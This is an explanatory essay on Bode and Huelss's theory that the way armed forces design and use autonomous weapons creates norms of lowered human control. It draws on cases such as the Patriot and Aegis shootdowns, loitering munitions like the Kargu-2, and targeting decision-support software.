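# Bode and Huelss on how military practice creates norms for autonomous weapons

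## What did Bode and Huelss claim in 2018, and whom were they correcting?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations has pressed them for a treaty. In February 2018, Bode and Huelss, two international relations scholars at the University of Kent, argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that standards for the use of force also arise from what armed forces do when they design, test, train with and use weapons. These practices can therefore settle what counts as acceptable before any treaty does, and largely out of public view. The paper challenged the assumption that any rules would come from the Geneva talks, with armed forces following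 whatever governments agreed.

Bode and Huelss offer their argument as a contribution to the debate about a ban, and they worry that established practice will make a binding agreement harder to reach. They do not oppose a ban or deny that treaties can create norms. In an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* four months earlier, they accepted that states might still ban some types of autonomous weapon (Bode and Huelss 2017). They also do not treat military habit as law. Customary international law requires a general practice of states and a belief that the law demands or permits it, and on their account the work of the few states developing these weapons falls well short of that.

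The article is also more a proposal for research than a report of findings. Its main example is a related technology, the remotely controlled drones that the United States has used against suspected terrorists. In much of the argument, Bode and Huelss say only that autonomous weapons "may" shape norms, but in the conclusion they write that practice will shape ideas of what is appropriate whether or not states impose a ban.

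### The terms

Bode and Huelss define a norm as a standard of appropriate action, and a practice as a patterned way of doing something in a social setting. Both definitions are broad, so an army that has come to regard a certain way of choosing targets as normal has acquired a norm, even if no law or treaty mentions it and no minister has publicly defended it.

Autonomy is harder to define. In their 2017 essay, Bode and Huelss took a distinction from robotics. An automated machine runs through a fixed sequence of actions, whereas an autonomous machine's actions depend on what its sensors detect. By this definition, a robotic vacuum cleaner is autonomous. Because this kind of autonomy needs very little intelligence, they urged governments to look at "stupid" weapons now. They thought the popular image of the Terminator encouraged everyone to wait and see.

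One of their examples is the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, which is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles an area, finds a target and explodes on it. The 2018 article is slightly inconsistent here, because Bode and Huelss write that fully autonomous weapons are not yet operational and, a little later, that the Harop can engage targets autonomously. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), they reduced this inconsistency by attributing autonomy to particular functions of a weapon, especially selecting and attacking targets, rather than to the whole weapon. They point out that many systems have several modes and could in principle attack without a human decision, even where armed forces do not currently operate them that way.

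Writers on the subject usually describe the human role in terms of a control loop. A human "in the loop" helps select the specific target and decides whether to use force. A human "on the loop" monitors a system that finds targets itself, and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the system selects and attacks targets without human input. These categories are not sharply separated. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) classes a weapon as fully autonomous even when a person supervises it, if the supervision is too limited to make a real difference. Christof Heyns, who did much to bring the subject to the UN as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the loop image crude because people also make decisions when they program a weapon, long before it meets a target.

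In 2013 the organisation Article 36 coined a phrase that doesn't mention the loop, "meaningful human control", for the proposed requirement that people keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. The phrase caught on in Geneva, but it can describe very different arrangements. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has ranked five levels of human supervision. At the highest, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. Lower down, a person chooses from a list drawn up by a program, and at the lowest, the program selects the target and gives the person a limited time to veto it. A government could describe all of these as human control. In 2018 there was no agreement on which of them was good enough, and Bode and Huelss expected practice to do much to settle the question.

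### The account of norms they criticised

Bode and Huelss were mainly correcting constructivists, the international relations scholars who hold that shared ideas, as well as power and material interest, shape what states want and do. The best-known constructivist model of how norms begin comes from a 1998 article by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. In their model, advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard. Once enough states have done so, the norm spreads to others, and officials eventually take it for granted. The campaign against autonomous weapons largely follows this model, with non-governmental organisations as the entrepreneurs and a treaty as the goal.

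From the mid-2000s, other constructivists, Antje Wiener prominent among them, found this sequence too simple. They argued that states interpret a norm differently and continue to dispute its meaning after accepting it. Bode and Huelss welcome the added complexity but think it leaves the basic model unchanged, because contestation still means argument about a norm that somebody has already put into words.

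Bode and Huelss therefore object that constructivists privilege deliberation, the open argument and negotiation about what the rules should be. Comprehensive restrictions on chemical and nuclear weapons came only after armies had used them in the two World Wars. Scholars have closely followed the public debates that came after this use, but have given much less thought to how certain ways of using the weapons came to seem appropriate, which is the stage that autonomous weapons have now reached. In the *Bulletin* essay, Bode and Huelss also cite security and technology specialist Herbert Lin's example of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined norms that states had already agreed on.

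Their other complaint is about the kind of norm that constructivists study. Nina Tannenwald's work on the non-use of nuclear weapons, for example, treats a norm as a standard of right and wrong. Bode and Huelss call these fundamental norms and do not doubt their importance. But armed forces also follow procedural norms, which are standards of what is suitable or efficient inside an organisation, and Bode and Huelss argue that these can change fundamental norms. Wiener's typology already included "standardised procedures", but she put them at the bottom, as the means of carrying out fundamental norms and the level least open to ethical dispute. Bode and Huelss also want to study how procedures influence fundamental norms, and they suspect that a standard may be more powerful because nobody disputes it.

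In a related criticism, they say that the lawyers and philosophers who had written most of the literature on autonomous weapons, critics and defenders alike, judged the weapons against a fixed idea of what is right. The lawyers asked whether such a weapon could tell civilians from combatants and keep harm in proportion, and whom to hold responsible when it failed. Philosophers asked whether a machine may ever take a life. Some, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, replied that a machine without fear or hatred might fight more humanely than a soldier. If using the weapons changes the idea of what is right, then finding that they comply with it is less reassuring than it seems.

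### The talks in Geneva up to 2017

The article appeared as the diplomacy was becoming more formal. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in 2013, and that year Heyns presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the UN Human Rights Council. Many of the states present wanted to continue the discussion under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. The CCW's members took up the subject that year and held three informal meetings of experts, starting in May 2014. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts with a mandate to discuss but not negotiate. Budget problems twice delayed the group's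 first meeting, which took place under an Indian chair in mid-November 2017.

By then 22 states, including Algeria, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, were calling for a pre-emptive ban. None was a major developer of the technology. Bode and Huelss count the United States, China, Israel, South Korea and Russia among those developers. China's position was ambiguous. In 2016 it had declared support for a binding protocol similar to the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before those weapons were fully operational, but it had not said what it meant by an autonomous weapon. If Bode and Huelss are right that norms come from practice, the small number of states calling for a ban was a less serious weakness than the fact that they were mostly not the ones whose laboratories and armed forces were producing that practice.

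### Two disputes over a definition

The talks also lacked an agreed definition of "autonomous." This mattered because each government's definition determines which of its own weapons a ban would cover.

In August 2017 the British Ministry of Defence issued new doctrine on unmanned aircraft. It applied the word "autonomous" only to a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight. No weapon in service could do that. The doctrine used "automated" for a system that responds to its sensors by following programmed rules, although many such systems would be autonomous under the definition from robotics.

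Britain had also declared that it possessed no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. Bode and Huelss pointed out that this pledge was only a weak moratorium once the ministry had raised the threshold for autonomy, since a future weapon that found and attacked targets by itself might not count as autonomous. The government's promise that its weapons would always remain under human control was also loose. It meant that a person would be involved in setting "appropriate parameters", and Bode and Huelss asked whether a programmer writing the targeting algorithm would satisfy it.

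Readers understood the American policy in opposite ways. On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, the first public policy of any country on these weapons. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines an autonomous weapon in much the same words as the start of this section, and includes even weapons that a human supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that a human operator has selected, though it may still find, track, identify and prioritize possible targets and time the shot. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, on the reasoning that the operator's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the intended target. The difference between the two categories therefore depends on what it means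 to "select" a target. The directive's glossary defines selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged, but does not specify what the operator has to do. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, dismissed the contrast as a distinction without a difference.

The 2012 text based its permissions on these categories. Semi-autonomous weapons could apply lethal force after the ordinary approval process. Human-supervised autonomous weapons could defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but could not select people as targets. Other autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment. Anything beyond this needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. If the military need was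 urgent, the deputy secretary could waive every condition of that review except the legal one.

Human Rights Watch called the policy "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons because, for up to ten years, it barred them from using lethal force unless senior officials decided otherwise. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* repeated this view, describing the policy as the world's first moratorium. Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), at first thought the directive showed some sensitivity to the problem of robots targeting humans, but by September 2013 he was more critical. In ICRAC's *US killer robot policy* he reported a Pentagon spokesman's answer that a ten-year expiry date is routine for such directives and that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". Officials could approve a lethal autonomous weapon whenever they judged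 that it met the listed criteria. Developers needed no extra signatures for semi-autonomous weapons, including those that a trivial modification or a hack might make autonomous. Gubrud concluded that the policy overrode a long-standing reluctance within the military and signalled to arms makers that the Pentagon was serious.

Bode and Huelss side with Gubrud, who has the better case on the wording, because a restriction that three officials can lift by signing a form is not a suspension. But the two camps agreed on more than their slogans suggested. Human Rights Watch had also listed the waivers and the expiry date, and had complained that nobody could tell what the directive meant by its central requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The camps disagreed about whether a demanding approval procedure would hold the technology back or clear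 the way for it, which only the Pentagon's later conduct could settle.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, adding a senior oversight group and clearer language. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told Breaking Defense (2023) that this was "not a major policy change". On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The analysis argues for widening the definition to cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that strikes them.

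## How can building and using a weapon create a norm?

The 2018 article describes the steps by which using a weapon can create a norm, but never lists them in order. First, the weapon offers an operational advantage. Its use then becomes routine, the army comes to see that routine as good procedure, and other armed forces copy it. Eventually, the procedure changes what people think a general principle requires.

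Bode and Huelss give several reasons an army might want to remove people from the immediate decision to attack. Software can process more data than a person. A weapon that needs approval is slower because it has to send its data to an operator and wait for a command, and an enemy can interfere with the radio link. Machines also keep the army's own soldiers out of danger and may cost less in the long run. The US Department of Veterans Affairs spent an estimated $213 billion on medical and disability payments between 2001 and 2016. In their *Bulletin* essay, Bode and Huelss quote a US Marine Corps lawyer who thought that human decision-making might "prove counterproductive" against an opponent of similar strength.

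An invented case shows how the later steps could work. An army buys a drone that detects armoured vehicles and asks an operator for approval before each attack. In a war with heavy jamming, the request often fails to get through, so units switch the drone to a mode in which it attacks any vehicle of the right type inside a marked area. This works, and instructors begin to teach it. The next model has a simpler control panel because nobody expects the operator to examine every target. An officer who still insists on examining each one now looks slow or badly trained, and the army has acquired what Bode and Huelss call a procedural norm.

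Building and using a weapon can create a norm when people go from thinking "this works" to thinking "this is how it should be done". Bode and Huelss explain this step with a distinction from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen. People follow a logic of consequences when they choose an action for its expected results, and a logic of appropriateness when they do what seems proper for someone in their position. Bode and Huelss suggest that the first logic can lead to the second. Rivals and allies then feel pressure to keep up. Bode and Huelss quote a complaint in a 2011 British doctrine note that the ministry's thinking lagged behind what was already possible.

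The procedure can change what a fundamental norm means, or it can replace the norm with a new standard. In the invented case, the government can keep promising human control, but the phrase now means only that a person chose the area and the type of target. The second could happen if officers and ministers come to judge whether a war is fought properly by speed or by the safety of their own troops.

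Some norm creation happens before anyone uses the weapon. Bode and Huelss (2024) discuss target profiles in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*. These are the patterns of sensor data, such as heat shapes or radar signatures, that a weapon treats as a target. A broad profile misses fewer enemy vehicles but also matches more things the army did not mean to hit. Whoever sets the acceptable error rate decides how much risk to bystanders is tolerable, even if it looks like an engineering choice.

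### Turning Wiener's order round

Antje Wiener sorts norms into three levels, with procedures carrying out fundamental norms. Fundamental norms are general, imprecise and the most disputed. Standardised procedures are narrow, precise and the least disputed. Organising principles fall in between on all three counts.

Bode and Huelss argue that the way militaries build and use weapons can shape norms. For example, the principle that armies must protect civilians doesn't specify how long an operator should spend checking a target. Militaries have to set that time in a procedure, so the procedure largely determines how much protection civilians get.

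Wiener could agree so far, since every general rule needs somebody to apply it. The stronger claim is that the procedure changes the principle itself, so that people outside the army also come to think a few seconds of checking is all that protecting civilians requires. The 2018 article's warnings depend on this stronger claim, but much of its theoretical argument supports the weaker one.

Bode and Huelss place the two kinds of norm in two overlapping spheres. Legal-public appropriateness covers human rights, accountability, transparency, the rule of law, limits on the use of force and the peaceful settlement of conflicts. Procedural-organisational appropriateness covers efficiency, discipline, obedience to orders, survival, tactics, deterrence and fighting the enemy. The second list mixes standards of conduct, such as obedience, with aims, such as survival and deterrence. An army can pursue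 an aim without having any norm about how to do so. The list is so broad that almost anything an army wants can count as a procedural norm.

### Why this is not customary law

Conduct can create rules through customary international law, but too few states are developing these weapons for that to happen. Customary law also requires a belief that the law obliges or permits the conduct. That belief may be missing, since the officers in the invented case may use the new mode simply because they find it efficient.

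In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) distinguishes "state practice", a legal term, from "state practices", a broader sociological term for patterned ways of doing things. She also distinguishes the international legal order from the normative order. The legal order consists of treaties, declarations, established custom and similar sources. The normative order includes all accepted interpretations of those sources, as well as unwritten standards. An army's hidden routine can therefore become part of the normative order without becoming law.

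On this account, practice affects law indirectly. As the two orders diverge, states share fewer expectations about what the law forbids, and the law restrains them less. Bode does not think every practice has this effect. Much depends on how many states take part and which ones, and she calls it an open, empirical question whether a disputed practice will be fully accepted.

Bode and Huelss accept that armed forces work within humanitarian and human rights law, but consider it ambiguous enough to leave states a good deal of discretion. The more precise a legal rule is, the less new content a procedure can add to it.

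### Drones and submarines

The main example in the 2018 article is the American drone programme. The military case for drones was that they struck precisely and put no American pilots or soldiers at risk. Bode and Huelss argue that these reasons then helped make drone strikes legitimate in the eyes of the public. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". The United States also relied on the "unwilling or unable" formula, which holds that a state may use force in self-defence on another country's territory if that country will not or cannot deal with the threat itself. Bode and Huelss think this will be hard to reverse, because other governments can now use the same freedom to use force.

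In their 2022 book, Bode and Huelss add that states agree less than they did ten years earlier about core legal standards, such as when a threat is imminent enough to justify self-defence. They also report that at least 102 countries had military drone programmes. The technology has therefore spread, but a government can fly drones without accepting the American view of targeted killing.

The drone case supports the claim that regular use of a weapon can loosen a norm without a new treaty, but it is much weaker evidence that this happens silently. In her 2023 article, Bode treats the practices around targeted killing as largely deliberative, since the United States and Israel defended them as self-defence. The voters in the poll also knew about the strikes and approved of them. Because people fly these drones by remote control, the case cannot show what happens when a machine selects the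 target.

In the *Bulletin* essay, Bode and Huelss give only one sentence to Herbert Lin's example of submarine warfare in the Second World War, but the history makes it a better example than this suggests. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not ordinarily sink a merchant ship without first taking its passengers and crew to safety. Germany ignored this rule in the Atlantic, as did the United States in the Pacific. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal treated the rule as still law and found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it but, citing British and American conduct, did not base his sentence on these breaches.

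This practice was no secret either, though, and it began with orders from the top. Submarine crews weakened a rule that states had already written, whereas Bode and Huelss expect autonomous weapons to set standards before any specific rule exists. The drones in the 2018 article and the submarines in the essay illustrate the mechanism but don't test it, because neither text compares them with weapons that armies used widely without any change in norms.

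### Pressures in the other direction

Bode and Huelss concede that armed forces also have reasons to resist autonomy. Armies depend on control, and many officers dislike giving it up. The US military has cancelled several programmes after investing heavily in them, and Bode and Huelss quote one source that detected "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms".

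Machines are also poor at judging social situations and ambiguous warnings. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. Bode and Huelss doubt that a system working within preprogrammed parameters could have made the same judgment.

Bode and Huelss conclude that, despite these pressures, development still points towards autonomous weapons, "with disastrous consequences for use of force thresholds". They do not explain why speed should take priority over control. If both are procedural norms, the theory can explain equally well why an army adopts a weapon and why it cancels one. To predict anything with the theory, they would have to specify when one norm prevails. Heavy jamming and very short warning times are plausible conditions, but the article does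 not compare cases with and without them.

### When is a habit a norm?

Bode and Huelss's definition of a norm requires a standard of appropriate action, which excludes things that armies do regularly but nobody in them thinks right, such as filing reports late. But Bode and Huelss (2018) also assume that the standards arising from practices turn into procedural norms "when becoming widespread", which sounds more like a measure of frequency. In *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, Huelss (2019) defines normal action as statistically average behaviour and says that this normality can itself set a framework for appropriate action, but how it does so needs explaining.

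*Normativity in practice*, an article on global protests, criticises research on international practices for a "conservative bias" towards treating them mainly as patterns. It defines normativity through the criteria people use to judge others' actions morally. This definition implies a stricter test, in which a researcher has to find somebody who treats a departure from the routine as wrong. For example, an instructor might correct it, or an inquiry might blame the officer responsible.

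One of Huelss's cases comes close to showing a norm. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and the crew escaped blame because they had followed procedure. The routine therefore excused them, which a mere habit could not do. Knowing whether the army would have criticised a crew that distrusted the system and held its fire would tell us more, but Huelss doesn't pursue that question. One inquiry also cannot show what other armies consider acceptable.

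The same test counts against the 2018 article's more speculative idea that complex weapons might define standards their programmers never intended. Unexpected behaviour by a machine is a malfunction or a surprise, and it becomes a norm only if people start to accept it as proper.

In their 2024 essay, Bode and Huelss distinguish normativity, which concerns duty and justice, from normality, which concerns what is typical. They take from Michel Foucault the idea that either can come first. In "normation", people start with a rule and measure conduct against it, whereas in "normalisation" they derive the standard from what is already average.

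Their example is SKYNET, an American surveillance programme that searched phone data for unusual patterns that might indicate terrorism. According to Huelss, it covered 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan. It wrongly identified Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because his work gave him unusual travel and call records. His journeys stood out only because most people's phones moved differently, not because anyone had made a rule against them.

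This case clearly shows an average becoming a potentially deadly criterion of suspicion, but it does not show that intelligence officers came to regard the program's criterion as the right way to choose targets. Bode and Huelss also acknowledge that researchers usually cannot separate normality from normativity in practice. They leave it to empirical work to determine which shapes the other in a given case, although this was the main thing they had hoped to establish in their 2018 article.

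### Is military advantage enough of an explanation?

A sceptic can explain every event in this account without norms. One state adopts a weapon because it helps win wars, and its rivals adopt it because they fear losing them. Bode and Huelss are open to this objection because most of the reasons they give for adoption are military advantages. They even attribute the demand not to fall behind other states to procedural norms, when "arms competition" would be enough to explain it.

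The two explanations make different predictions. If only advantage matters, an army should drop a routine once it stops being useful and adopt any weapon that clearly helps. A norm would make the army keep the routine longer or reject a useful weapon. The cancelled American programmes may therefore be better evidence for organisational norms than the successful ones. But this holds only if officers cancelled them because they disliked delegating attacks, rather than because of cost or poor performance, and the 2018 article does not establish their reason.

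Military advantage may well explain why armies start using these weapons, but a norm could still form afterwards and make the practice harder to reverse and easier to justify to outsiders. This narrower claim is more defensible. It also fits the 2022 book, in which Bode and Huelss reject technological determinism and endorse the legal scholar Maya Brehm's argument that people create the appearance of inevitability.

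### Deliberation inside the armed forces

Another difficulty is that much of what Bode and Huelss call practice involves deliberation. Officials drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, senior leaders approved it, and campaigners argued publicly about its meaning. British doctrine also comes from people deciding what the rules should be.

Huelss partly answers this. He accepts that manuals and training can lay down procedures, but says that procedures more often develop without guidelines or depart from them. He gives no evidence of how often this happens. Bode calls the line between deliberative and non-deliberative practices an ideal type, an analytical simplification that real cases only approximate. The 2024 essay emphasizes a different contrast, between what happens in public and what happens out of sight. This is an improvement, because a closed discussion among officers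 may be as careful as any debate in Geneva, but it excludes other governments and the people whom the weapon may kill.

Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, then examines how participants in the public talks in Geneva responded to a standard formed out of public view. The standard she identifies is that a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force is normal and appropriate. She finds that participants ignored it, distanced themselves from it or positively acknowledged it, but did not scrutinise it. A military standard can therefore become more established in public debate simply because nobody challenges it, a link that the 2018 article lacked. However, the argument requires independent evidence that the standard exists. Without it, researchers could mistake a government's silence for acceptance of a norm when the government had never noticed one.

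Such evidence is hard to get. Jason Highley, a US Navy commander who reviewed the 2022 book for the *Air and Space Power Journal*, complains that Bode and Huelss try to move beyond legal frameworks but keep using them "as a crutch". He suspects they do so because legal deliberation is the main way implicit norms become explicit, and he thinks it obscures the links between their two spheres. Bode and Huelss acknowledge in the 2024 essay that hidden practices leave no record of debate to study. They recommend interviews and participant observation, though armed forces decide whom to let in.

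Highley also objects that the book treats procedural norms as less legitimate than deliberative ones. He points out that the habit of fixing human-machine errors with better technology, which Bode and Huelss criticise, is itself a procedural norm and may reduce those errors faster than diplomacy can. He is right that a norm is not bad merely because it grew out of practice, since a targeting checklist that spares civilians is also a procedural norm. Bode and Huelss can reply that an army should not decide alone how much risk civilians must bear, but that argument is about accountability and does not follow from their theory of how norms form.

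## What evidence is there that practice has lowered the standard of human control?

Most of the evidence comes from AutoNorms, a project that Bode began at the University of Southern Denmark in August 2020 with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. It studies how norms on autonomous weapons develop in China, France, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. According to *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the EU's CORDIS summary of the project up to January 2025, the main finding is that military practice has produced the norm Bode described in 2023, which treats a reduced human role as appropriate. The evidence that human control has weakened is much stronger than the evidence that states think the weaker version is good enough, and the finding 
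combines both claims.

Armed forces keep most of this practice secret, so the researchers study it indirectly. Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, reports that they observe UN meetings, talk to diplomats on the sidelines and join closed expert meetings where nobody may reveal who said what. They also read manufacturers' press releases, technical briefs and interviews, and compare weapons with better-documented civilian products that use the same technology. They cannot watch military exercises in Russia or China. Accidents are especially useful because people then speak more openly about how a system works.

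In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) brings together the results for air defence systems, loitering munitions and decision support systems. She concludes that over several decades states have come to accept a reduced form of human control, without anyone intending it.

### Air defence

At least 89 states operate air defence systems, which detect, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Designers automated them because low-flying anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to react. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system can fire at anything that meets its programmed criteria, and the operator can only try to stop it.

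Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 of these systems, which at least 60 states have used. Eleven protect a ship or base at short range, 11 cover a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts drew on information from manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and the press. Human control is hard to measure from such sources, so they instead looked at how long a system in automatic mode takes between detecting a target and attacking it, and how many targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems, including the Crotale and the Goalkeeper, reportedly take about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets simultaneously. These figures describe the machines rather than what their operators do, but they show how little time a person has to veto an attack in automatic mode.

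In her policy note, Bode describes three problems that operators face. They lose track of the situation because automation has turned them from controllers into supervisors, who have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to act fast. They also cannot follow how systems this complex reach their conclusions; the American Patriot, for example, uses more than 3.5 million lines of code. Finally, they often have only seconds to decide.

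Bode and Watts then examined five cases in which air defence systems destroyed the wrong aircraft. Automation contributed much more to some than to others.

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down the British Tornado that Huelss discusses and an American F-18, killing three crew members. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to fire. The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but kept promising a technical fix instead of warning its operators.

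The Patriot is also the best example of a standard falling over time. The army used it in automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. According to official figures, it destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its success rate below 9 per cent. Even so, over the next 12 years the army became so confident in the automatic mode that it gave crews less training and used less experienced people. This is close to the step from "this works" to "this is how it should be done", except that the Patriot probably worked much less well than the army thought.

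In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing. Aegis had added to the confusion by automatically changing the airliner's track number, and the old number then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The crew were also fighting Iranian gunboats, under rules of engagement that Washington had loosened after an Iraqi attack on another American ship. The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, received the same radar data, and its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. Automation contributed to the disaster by confusing the Vincennes crew, but they did not trust the machine too much and, if anything, trusted it too little.

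Automation probably mattered less in January 2020, when an Iranian crew using a Russian-made Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176 people. Commanders had warned the crew that cruise missiles were coming. According to Iran's account, the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not reach his superiors, and he had about ten seconds to decide. The time was short largely because the Tor's radar has a short range. An airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would probably not have confused the two, which suggests that the crew were in manual mode and a person made the mistake.

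The role of automation is least clear in the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher apparently had no link to civilian air traffic control and was operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it. Bode and Watts could not establish whether it was in automatic mode. Even if it was not, the crew's lack of information could explain the mistake.

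The claim that operators have only seconds fits Flight 752 better than the Tornado or Flight 655. Operators had a minute in the Tornado case and about four minutes in the Flight 655 case, and in both, the lack of reliable information was at least as serious as the lack of time.

A study of failures also cannot show how often operators correctly overrule a machine, because a decision to hold fire rarely leads to a public inquiry. Weaker human control does not always produce worse results. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, having a human in the loop is sometimes worse than having none in systems that must react faster than people can, such as those that defend ships. Some upgrades have also not reduced the operator's role. One added an infrared camera to the Crotale, so that operators can see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

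### Loitering munitions

Air defence systems guard a fixed place or a ship, and their targets are mostly missiles and aircraft. Loitering munitions fly out to look for targets, which increasingly include people. Watts and Bode (2023) describe 24 models in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. In the accompanying report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) found that 14 of these were suitable for attacking people and that makers advertised 18 for use in towns and cities.

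At least 15 militaries now have loitering munitions, according to Bode's policy note. The anti-personnel models she studied can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. When soldiers launch one, they may not know exactly what it will hit or where, and civilians may enter the area before it attacks.

Most makers say an operator must approve each attack, and many models allow the operator to call one off. All 24 models have some automated navigation, which does not mean they can choose targets. But at least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or other objects. Bode and Watts conclude that many models could already attack without human approval, and suspect that armies may eventually allow this. Much of their evidence is advertising, and they warn that makers tend to exaggerate autonomy to customers and understate it to the UN.

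The Turkish Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter, shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya called it a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel said that forces allied to the Libyan government had used drones and weapons of this kind a year earlier against retreating fighters loyal to General Khalifa Haftar, and that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers reported this as the first autonomous attack on people. But the panel gave the episode only one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and it did not say outright that the Kargu-2 had operated autonomously or had killed anyone.

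The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone used autonomy mostly for navigation, and STM wrote in its new brochures that an operator fully controlled each strike. But in 2018 STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and the ability to "fire-and-forget" once someone had entered the target's coordinates.

Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language and not the drone. This is plausible, but the old advertising doesn't prove the panel right, because an operator who enters coordinates has already chosen where to attack. The case is good evidence that a company was marketing autonomous attack, but much weaker evidence that anyone used it. The change in wording also suggests that selling a weapon that could attack people without human approval was still embarrassing in 2021, and therefore that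 such weapons were not yet publicly acceptable.

### Ukraine and the 2018 article

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence of use. In October 2022 a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, Yaroslav Honchar, said his country was already carrying out fully robotic operations without human intervention. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian loitering munitions use force without human approval in the last stage of flight.

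How much this matters depends on whether a person has selected the target before the last stage. If an operator picks out a tank and the munition follows it after losing radio contact, the munition is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. It would be one if it chose among several vehicles itself. Makers openly advertise the ability to keep following a target that an operator has selected. The American Switchblade, for example, can do this with a moving target.

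Some of what the 2018 article said about technology is now out of date. Its statement that fully autonomous weapons were not yet operational was already doubtful, because the Israeli Harpy can search for enemy radar and attack it without further approval, and it can no longer be relied on after the reports from Ukraine. The article named five main developers, but by 2023 companies in as many as 24 countries, prominently Turkey, were producing loitering munitions. This makes it harder to say that only a few states are involved in the practice, although an army can own loitering munitions without letting them choose targets.

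### Decision support systems

Decision support systems, which are not themselves weapons, analyse data and propose targets or actions, and a person makes the decision. They therefore influence an attack much earlier than a missile's guidance system does, and several may contribute to the same decision.

One danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output more than one's own judgment. An analyst who receives a proposed target may look for reasons to confirm it and miss an innocent explanation that the software had no data about. Bode notes that this tendency is stronger under pressure, which is normal in war. Software can also produce targets faster than people can investigate them, so each one gets less attention. In her policy note, Bode also identifies action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing.

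Psychologists have documented these biases well, but the evidence that they affect targeting is thinner. It comes mainly from press reports about Ukraine, Israel's war in Gaza and Project Maven, an American programme. Bode considers these cases representative because they cover diverse uses. But they are also the cases that journalists were able to report, and we cannot tell from them how often analysts reject the software's proposals.

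Maven has since played a large part in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The system, which the software company Palantir supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages at least one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each, because many people can work on different targets at once.

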